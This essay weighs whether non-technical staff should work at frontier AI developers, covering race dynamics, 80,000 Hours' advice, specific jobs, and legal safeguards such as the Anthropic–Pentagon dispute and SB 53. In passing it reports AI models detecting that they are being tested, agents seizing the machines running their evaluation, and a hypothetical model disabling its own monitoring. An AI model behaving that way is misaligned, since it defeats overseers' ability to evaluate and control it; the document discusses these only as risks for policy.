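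Hao says rivals had known for more than two years that large language models worked, and committed to them once ChatGPT showed that people wanted to use them and that the investment might pay off. This makes commercial staff more important to the race than they might seem, because signing up customers shows rivals that there is money to be made. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He also argues that the people who later founded Anthropic did much of the work while telling themselves that somebody else would soon have done it.

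Applying this to 2026 is risky, because in 2020 most of OpenAI's competitors were barely trying, so one success could change their plans. Google, Meta and xAI now spend heavily on AI regardless, and they already know that banks buy it. A single sale, such as Anthropic signing another bank, probably does very little to spur them on. A company's overall success might still spur them, particularly if it shows that some new and more dangerous use of AI is profitable.

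Defenders of a careful developer reply that its success may crowd out a careless one, since both compete for the same chips, researchers and investors. A clear lead might also reduce the pressure to race. Mowshowitz, asked for the best case for going faster, said that a close race between developers is extremely harmful, so it would be better for one company or a small group to be well ahead. The leaders could then slow down near the end of the race and still have time to make their systems safe.

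OpenAI tried something like this around 2019. According to Hao, Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should make its language models as large as possible, as fast as possible, but not release them immediately. That would have given his team a lead and time to work on safety. OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale anyway, and the launch drew rivals' attention to the method. Amodei reportedly felt that Sam Altman had misled him about the release. The main lesson is that a researcher or a recruiter can help a company get ahead but usually has no say over what its leaders do with the lead.

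Anthropic's recent decisions are better evidence for the crowding-out argument. It has delayed the main training run for its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. As of December 2026, these decisions are much too recent to show whether Anthropic will stick to them or whether OpenAI and Google will catch up.

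A careful developer can crowd out some competitors while attracting others. Anthropic could take customers and researchers from a less careful rival this year and still convince new investors to back other AI companies next year. The crowding-out reply works only if the careful developer drives competitors away faster than it attracts them, and ChatGPT's launch had the opposite effect on a large scale.

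### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh adds an argument about trust between developers. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing his letter in late November 2026. His job was technical. He started in research on training models to use computers, and went on to lead an internal team that ran research infrastructure. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, which he updated on 1 December, writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. (The letter's web address contains the phrase "the paradox of competitive altruism", which is a good name for his argument.)

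Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere and that their good intentions are part of the problem. If employees believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. Almost any compromise on safety can then look worthwhile if it keeps the company from falling behind. He was disturbed by how strong a case anyone had to make for a decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

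He says Anthropic's strategy changed gradually. At first it wasn't sure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also says that competition weakened its safety policies. For example, he says Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep what business customers send to its models, and then changed its mind. Keeping the data would presumably help it detect misuse, but some customers want privacy and can switch to another developer.

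Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race. It has itself advanced the frontier, and its success has pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). These are an insider's judgements, and he doesn't estimate how much time the world has lost.

Zarkesh is more worried about the damage to cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. If its rivals turned out to be decent, much of that justification would disappear, so Anthropic has a reason to think badly of them. Its staff have a reason too, because they would otherwise have to consider that work they are proud of may have done harm. Zarkesh says he only recognised how much this had affected his own thinking after he left and talked to people at other companies.

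This matters because developers have begun to discuss how to slow down together. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and give a rough idea of how good its basic training was. Companies usually keep such figures secret. Zarkesh calls the disclosure a true olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. He accepts that the figures are a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits the company. But he argues that every measure will favour somebody, and doubts that a company that distrusts its rivals this much could accept a measure that left it worse off. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Business Insider, says he also criticised Amodei for giving the disclosure a single sentence in an essay. He thought it was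 hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence.

Zarkesh and Karnofsky disagree mainly about Anthropic's rivals. Karnofsky thinks too many developers ignore the risk, while Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's competitors have come to share many of its fears. Some evidence supports Zarkesh. Fortune (2026) reported in September, around the time the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considered a race towards self-improving AI risky. Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and also favoured binding rules for all of them. Such statements are weaker evidence than publishing closely guarded figures, which requires some sacrifice. But neither shows what Elon Musk or developers in China would do, and Karnofsky's argument depends on holdouts like them.

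Both men have a personal stake in their views. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Zarkesh publicly quit his job there and would find it uncomfortable to conclude that he was wrong to leave. They disagree about Anthropic's rivals, and each knows less about the inside of those companies than about the inside of Anthropic.

Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and its recent decisions to slow down, and he doesn't say it should close. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops. If he is right, a policy or communications job there could do good or harm regardless of how much money the company makes. Staff could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach by helping Anthropic and OpenAI trust each other, or harder by presenting OpenAI as the villain.

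### Lending a company respectability

Some critics think that employees who worry about AI risk do harm just by working at a developer. When well-known safety advocates join one, outsiders may conclude that the danger is under control, or that building such systems must be acceptable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", meaning that it makes an unsolved safety problem look manageable. He agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but he thinks this makes the effect worse, because if even they build AI, it seems fine for anyone to.

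Ellen makes a similar complaint about the early language models. He argues that if people who openly wanted to go faster had built them, the safety community would at least have had a clear position. Instead, it had to decide whether to support friends who were doing what it feared.

This objection applies most directly to communications staff and recruiters, since part of their work is to make the company look responsible. It hardly applies to an accountant with no public profile. The effect is also hard to test. A lawmaker who sees safety advocates at a developer might worry less, or might take the danger more seriously because people who profit from AI are warning about it. Anthropic's public warnings probably have both effects to some degree.

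Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the safety problem but needed a different approach to government. He also said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A developer that said this as often as it announced new models would be harder to accuse of tractability washing, and its communications staff would have a large say in whether it did so.

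Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic can be the best of the available developers and still fall short of what the situation requires. He credits it with taking stands that required sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate, and he adds that its very good models are "not entirely a good thing". He says Anthropic looks great to people who think competence and real concern for safety can solve the problem, while things look grim to those who think the problem is much harder. A recruiter could honestly tell a candidate all of this, but doing so would make the job harder to fill.

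## The case for judging each job by what it does

Some people would start by judging the job rather than the company, because two employees of the same company can affect AI risk in opposite ways. A salesperson at OpenAI helps to pay for its next model, while a colleague who stops thieves from copying that model makes a catastrophe less likely, even if OpenAI is reckless. On this view, knowing the employer and the job title isn't enough to decide whether to take a job. The applicant also has to find out which tasks they would do and which decisions those tasks would affect.

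80,000 Hours holds a version of this view. It recommends four kinds of work at frontier developers: safety research and engineering, some research and advocacy on AI governance, designing the company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security. Because these jobs target major causes of the risk, 80,000 Hours thinks people in them can reduce it even at a company that makes things worse overall. It thinks the vast majority of other jobs mainly help the company succeed. So an accountant who accepts this view still has to decide whether the employer's success is good.

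### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* was fairly open to jobs outside safety. The advisers would have preferred slower progress and thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, broadly speaking. But they guessed that many jobs that advanced them, especially junior ones, would be harmless, and that it was sometimes right to recommend even jobs that might be harmful. They put a lot of weight on career capital because they thought someone just starting out has little effect on the world either way, so what that person learns matters more.

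They also found it plausible that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all balancing success and caution well. When a reader asked how to choose between them, the reply was that 80,000 Hours had no confident view. In May 2024 it still described the three companies as "reasonably inclined towards safety", in a copy of the guide that it had retitled *Should you work at a leading AI company?*

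80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the guide that same month because it had become more worried about frontier developers over the previous year. Much of the worry concerned OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had fired Sam Altman in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety research team resigned, complaining of a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the 20% of OpenAI's compute that the company had publicly promised it. OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

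The August 2024 revision advises readers to avoid jobs in business, marketing, human resources, sales, operations, product, design, communications and fundraising unless they trust both the company's leadership and its structures. OpenAI's board crisis shows why an applicant might want to check both. The board had the formal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last, so an applicant could not have relied on that power.

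80,000 Hours suggests judging trustworthiness by what a company has spent money on or given up. Staff are a poor guide, since people who believe in a company's decisions are more likely to work there. 80,000 Hours also warns that all these companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which will make them behave more alike. As they do, it becomes harder to justify an exception for the trustworthy ones.

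80,000 Hours is more positive about operations staff who support a safety team, but it says so only in a footnote and admits it hasn't written much about such jobs.

### Wiblin's appeal to staff

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, went further in an appeal to staff at AI companies that 80,000 Hours (2026) published on 22 October. Many technical employees, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, believed that developers might be able to hand AI research over to AI systems entirely in 2027, or else in 2028 or 2029. Wiblin argued that anyone who shares this belief should make sure their job either delays recursive self-improvement or makes it less likely to end badly. 80,000 Hours' *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work* (2026) lists eight changes that he thought should affect the decision, all of which he called debatable:

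- Companies can currently monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before answering. This will probably stop working unless they make a big effort to preserve it.
- Fixing the visible symptoms of a deep problem achieves little if nobody is solving the problem itself.
- Safety tests need to become much more credible, because they currently mislead the public.
- Helping to make models more capable looks worse than it used to, especially if it brings recursive self-improvement forward.
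- There is less and less need for help with purely commercial work.
- Slowing progress at the frontier is now clearly necessary, and working towards it is a huge new opportunity.
- Staff have a shrinking window in which to organise as a group and influence events.
- New opportunities outside the companies are worth considering.

The summary doesn't include an argument for the claim about commercial work, but two reasons seem plausible. First, money is less scarce than it was. Since its share sale, Anthropic has had so much cash that one more contract hardly changes what it can afford. Second, there is less time. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, much of the income from a customer who signs in late 2027 will come too late to pay for safety work before that happens.

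Anthropic may need salespeople more than ever to meet its compute commitments, which is a reason to doubt what Wiblin said. But the revenue they bring in would pay for chips, and Wiblin was addressing people who want to make AI safer.

Two of his other points apply at least as much to non-technical staff as to researchers. An agreement to slow down would need people to draft it, negotiate it and explain it to the public. A group of employees who want to influence management is stronger if it includes the people who run recruiting and sales. Outside the companies, AI safety organisations struggle to fill senior operations jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*.

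### The dispute over OpenAI's job adverts

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and had described the openings on it as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. In 2023 the openings included an IT support job at OpenAI. After Remmelt Ellen complained, 80,000 Hours dropped two of the jobs he had questioned and kept most of the rest.

A bigger argument began on 3 July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that nobody should give it free help with recruiting. Raemon cited two waves of departures by safety staff, as well as agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company, which made it hard to treat their silence as reassuring.

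Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. They would need a plan for working in a hostile environment and the strength to stick to their own judgement, and a job board can't select for either. Raemon would have preferred to remove security jobs too, but considered it reasonable to keep them. Raemon also thought Anthropic's jobs should be removed, but found the case for that less clear.

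Conor Barnes, who manages the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. He still wanted to list some of its jobs, because he saw the board as a list of opportunities, not an endorsement of employers. Since the news about OpenAI a month earlier, he had dropped its jobs with a looser connection to safety and listed only those in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop its models leaking to competitors, and that the world is better off if it succeeds.

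Raemon and Barnes agreed that business and general operations jobs at OpenAI didn't belong on the board, but they still disagreed about whether an outsider can recognise a real safety job. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised alignment researcher job was mostly capabilities work. Barnes preferred to judge whole teams by their stated purpose. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if the company rewrote its goals to put less emphasis on safety. That test is usable for a research team but hard to apply to a security or communications team, which may do its job well and publish no research.

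Other commenters doubted that the listings did much good. They argued that anyone suited to a safety job at OpenAI had surely heard of the company, so a listing might mainly vouch for OpenAI. On the forum LessWrong, where the post was also published, one commenter called it irresponsible to send people to OpenAI without warning them how it treated its employees. Another commenter suggested two separate lists, one of employers that 80,000 Hours would endorse and one of jobs that might do good regardless of the employer.

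80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI jobs on its board, with a stronger warning. About a month later, the note beside them said that 80,000 Hours "posts" certain OpenAI positions, rather than "recommends" them, and linked to concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the note now mentioned "concerns about doing harm" instead of "considerations". 80,000 Hours was stricter with OpenAI than with Anthropic, which still had 33 jobs on the board by Ellen's count.

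### Five jobs, judged by their tasks

Developers publish little about who decides what, so the decisions linked to each job here are partly inferred from what such jobs usually involve.

Enterprise salespeople, who sell to large organisations, decide which customers to pursue and influence prices and contract terms. Some of those terms affect safety. For example, if a bank asks the developer to keep no record of its requests, the salesperson can push colleagues for an exception or persuade the bank to accept monitoring. Salespeople may also be the first to notice that a customer's plans look suspicious. But companies usually pay them partly by commission, so someone who loses a deal over safeguards also loses income.

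The larger effect of a sales job is the revenue it brings in, and whether that is good depends almost entirely on the company. A new law could change this. 80,000 Hours reports that Wiblin wants Congress to consider requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, which a regulator could raise to slow research. Chips that are serving a bank can't train a new model at the same time, so under such a law a salesperson would help keep chips busy with existing models. Without the law, the bank's payments can buy more chips for both purposes.

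Finance staff affect how easily a company can pause development. A finance director helps decide how much to raise, what to promise investors, and how much compute to order years in advance. The director could negotiate the right to delay or cancel orders, or keep enough cash to survive six months without a new model. Either would be valuable because a pause is expensive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

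The same reserve could also pay for a sprint, and the chief executive will probably decide how to use it. The benefit of a fundraiser's work therefore depends on the company about as much as a salesperson's does. A junior accountant has even less say, but at any developer they could usefully track safety spending separately. Publishing the figure would need a manager's approval.

A recruiter for a safety team decides where to look for candidates, whom to put forward and how hard to pursue them. If they fill ten posts a year and each would otherwise have stayed empty for two more months, the team gains 20 months of work. The overall gain to safety is smaller if some of the new staff leave safety jobs elsewhere. It also depends on the company's attitude, because the researchers need compute and managers who act on their findings. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team within about a year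 of setting it up.

Recruiters also hear why people turn the company down. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that developers are scared of losing staff who conclude that their employer is one of the bad guys. A recruiter who reports candidates' objections honestly gives managers a reason to behave better, while one who is good at persuading candidates to join anyway reduces that pressure. Recruiters might also have to suggest other roles to people who apply for risk-reducing jobs, which 80,000 Hours has heard of companies doing.

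Communications staff influence what the public learns about a model, how prominently and how soon. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. A press officer might argue for putting the testers' conclusion at the top of the announcement, or might help to play it down.

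These jobs look worst when a company's actions don't match its public image. Wiblin accuses Anthropic, which says it wants regulation, of quietly circulating a draft federal law that would make dangerous training very hard to stop. The commerce secretary would have to prove an imminent risk to a single court, and each order to halt training would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans. Wiblin concedes that the White House would keep other powers, such as export controls. But if he describes the draft fairly, staff who promote it as a safety measure are misleading people. 80,000 Hours gives communications as its example of a job whose value depends on how responsible the company is. An honest press officer at a careless company can improve individual statements, but managers can still overrule the officer.

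Operations staff who work on security or incident response have the strongest case for being useful at any AI developer. They might keep track of who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would copy), check suppliers, or run practice drills. In an emergency, they might make sure the right people are awake and have the authority to shut a system down. In the Hugging Face hack of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. A good operations manager could save hours in stopping such agents, but can't make them trustworthy.

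Barnes's point about leaks applies here, because a company doesn't need to care about humanity to want its models back under control. Once it has contained the incident, though, its interests diverge from the public's, and a careless company may want to tell nobody. The value of reporting an incident to outsiders therefore depends on the company much more than the value of stopping it does.

### How far tasks can be separated from the company

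A shared budget can cancel the benefit of a useful task. Suppose a safety team has 100 researchers and a new operations manager saves each of them 5% of their time. The team can now do the work of about 105 people. If executives have fixed the size of the team, the company gets about five researchers' worth of extra safety work. If they have instead decided how much safety work is enough, the manager does the same tasks, but executives can leave about five posts empty and spend the salaries on the next model.

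Which of these happens depends on the company, so the value of even the jobs that 80,000 Hours likes best depends partly on the employer. OpenAI's unkept promise of compute suggests that safety teams may not get their promised budgets even when the commitment is public. An applicant could ask whether the team received the positions and compute that managers promised it the year before. A team that always gets less than it was promised probably has plenty of useful work left undone, but the company's executives may also take back whatever a new colleague saves.

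Security work can speed up AI development. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more safety tests. The faster the security staff worked, the sooner training could restart. A developer that actually waits for its safeguards will therefore speed up if it hires better security staff, while one that would have gone ahead regardless gets only the protection. On this point alone, security work does more good at the careless company. The extra speed at the careful company is probably a small drawback, since a stolen frontier model could put a less careful group ahead by many months.

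A company can also discard safeguards that its staff have worked hard to run. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. An operations manager at OpenAI could do every task well and still have some of that work undone because of another company's decision.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that larger models are more likely to be catastrophically dangerous, that nobody can know at what point they become so, and that the leading developers spend most of their resources on capability instead of alignment. The post calls this work "net irresponsible" and says one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. This is a good reason not to help a developer grow, but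 it doesn't show that a guard makes a dangerous company more dangerous, unless the guard also frees up money, speeds up a launch or makes the company look respectable. Those effects exist, but they seem small compared with the theft of a model. The post also warns that a developer may forbid its researchers to share their discoveries with anyone else. This is a bigger problem for people who support safety researchers, because their work would then help only that developer.

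Even if someone judges the tasks correctly when they accept a job, the tasks may change. A recruiter who has filled every post on a safety team may then be asked to help hire capabilities researchers, and an operations manager whose team closes may have to choose between joining a product team and leaving. 80,000 Hours advises employees to watch for such changes and act on them. It helps to ask beforehand who will set the priorities, what happened to the last person in the job, and whether the safety team can refuse to lend its staff. The employer isn't bound by its answers, so 80,000 Hours also suggested in 2023 that people keep enough savings to live on for at least six to twelve months.

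## Which safety decisions pass through the legal department

Security staff can protect people even at a careless company. Lawyers might too, because some of a developer's safeguards exist only as legal text. A limit on what a customer may do with a model can be one clause in a contract, and a committee's power to stop a release can be one paragraph in the company's governing documents. These safeguards fail if the wording is vague or nobody can enforce it.

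Most of a developer's lawyers probably never work on such clauses. Those who do usually advise executives, who make the decision. A lawyer can still matter a lot by suggesting an option nobody had considered or by warning that a plan is illegal. Public records rarely show which in-house lawyer did this, so it is hard to tell how much any one lawyer changed.

### A limit that existed only in a contract

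The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

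The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see directly how the department used Claude, so it relied on the department to comply.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", which would have left existing law as the only limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

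Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged draft contract wording by email for three months. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

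The executives seem to have decided to refuse. According to the court, Amodei conducted the correspondence, and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. Lawyers presumably helped turn the two bans into contract wording, which Anthropic then needed lawyers to defend. An outside firm, WilmerHale, filed Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so the company's in-house lawyers probably directed the case more than they argued it.

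The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won in the first and lost in the second:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date and result | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government (2–1) |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise manipulate it |
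| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract term |

The San Francisco court noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after banning it, which made little sense if officials expected sabotage. In Washington, the decision depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

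On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

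For now, the Washington ruling makes a clause like Anthropic's riskier for every developer, and a cautious lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against copying it. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the judges noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

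Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also objects to such clauses on principle, arguing that the military can't plan properly if an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government, but they have no say over a company's usage policy. This is a good argument against a supplier the military can't replace, but it is weaker here because Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

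Anthropic was easy to replace, which also limits what its refusal achieved. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had signed deals of the kind Anthropic refused. The clause kept Claude out of two uses, but it may not have prevented either use. Neither ban makes a developer less likely to lose control of its own system.

Google's military contract shows how much can depend on drafting. Google has said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Researchers who resigned reply that Google can see little of what the Pentagon does with its models and has no clear power to stop a particular use. A former employee writing in Transformer, an AI policy publication, says the deal restricts neither use. These accounts could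 be partly consistent if the contract forbids both uses but doesn't let Google check for them or cut off the customer. In that case, a lawyer who negotiated those two rights would have made the restrictions much stronger.

### Safety plans with legal force

Until recently, a developer could usually ignore its own safety framework without breaking a law written for the purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that for the largest companies. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

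- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

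The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

Lawyers have to interpret these duties, often quickly. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model switched off its own monitoring during routine coding work, one lawyer might decide that this didn't show a materially higher risk and advise against reporting it, while another might advise reporting it in case it did.

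SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to make safety frameworks vaguer. A company breaks the law if it promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test and then releases one anyway, but it can legally release the model if it promised only to consider the result. A lawyer who worries about AI risk could argue for the firm promise, but colleagues will expect the legal department to limit the company's legal risk.

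OpenAI has already had a dispute about such wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking but had left out safeguards that its framework required for such models. According to Fortune, OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A clearer sentence in the framework would have settled the matter before the release.

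New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report an incident within 72 hours.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out the details. It generally calls for outside experts to evaluate the models, and it gives companies five days to make a first report of stolen weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

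California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of that year alone would be about $1 billion. An in-house lawyer who wants executives to delay a release therefore has a much stronger financial argument under European law than under Californian law.

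### Warning investors

Securities law gives developers another reason to put their concerns in writing. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the prospectus misstates or omits a material fact, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

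Lawyers have to check the prospectus against what employees say in public. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its share sale when one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dismissing the danger in the prospectus would then have exposed the company to lawsuits. The prospectus Anthropic published the next month listed unintended behaviour by its models as the first risk.

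These rules protect investors, so they cover dangers to the public only to the extent that those dangers could cost the company money. After the sale, the company must disclose a material cyberattack on its own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material, but no such deadline applies to a failed safety test. A lawyer could still argue that a company valued largely on its future models should tell shareholders when one of them fails such a test badly.

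OpenAI is preparing a share sale of its own, so its lawyers will soon have to decide how frankly to describe the same dangers.

### Who can overrule whom

Lawyers also draft the rules on who can stop a chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an unusual example. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees can't veto a release themselves, so to stop one they have to choose directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive.

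The 2023 design also had "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees could therefore resist pressure from a few investors, but not from nearly all of them. The lawyers who set the size of that supermajority decided how much protection the trust offers.

Lawyers outside OpenAI strongly influenced its current structure. In December 2024, the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged this in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

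OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model, even if the company's own rules would allow its release. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

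On paper, the committee has stronger powers than Anthropic's trustees because it can stop a release directly. But after the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the Foundation's board and the company's, so the Foundation's directors would often have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors. Delaware asked for only two Foundation directors from outside the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023 showed that directors also need staff and investors to accept their decisions.

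Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they also obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to a 2024 report in TIME. It isn't clear who could have enforced that promise once Google owned DeepMind. The former employee writing in Transformer calls DeepMind an experiment in responsible corporate governance that failed when Google signed the Pentagon deal.

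### Gag clauses and subpoenas

The legal skills used to restrict the Pentagon can also be used to restrict former colleagues. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quotes a description by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement. The agreement also barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

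Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI stopped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. The lawyers who drafted those documents must have known about these powers, even if Altman didn't.

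Google DeepMind put a similar restriction in some British employees' contracts. It became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and wasn't supposed to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had quit earlier that month, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he had formally complained in September that the clause made no exception for legally protected disclosures, and nothing had changed.

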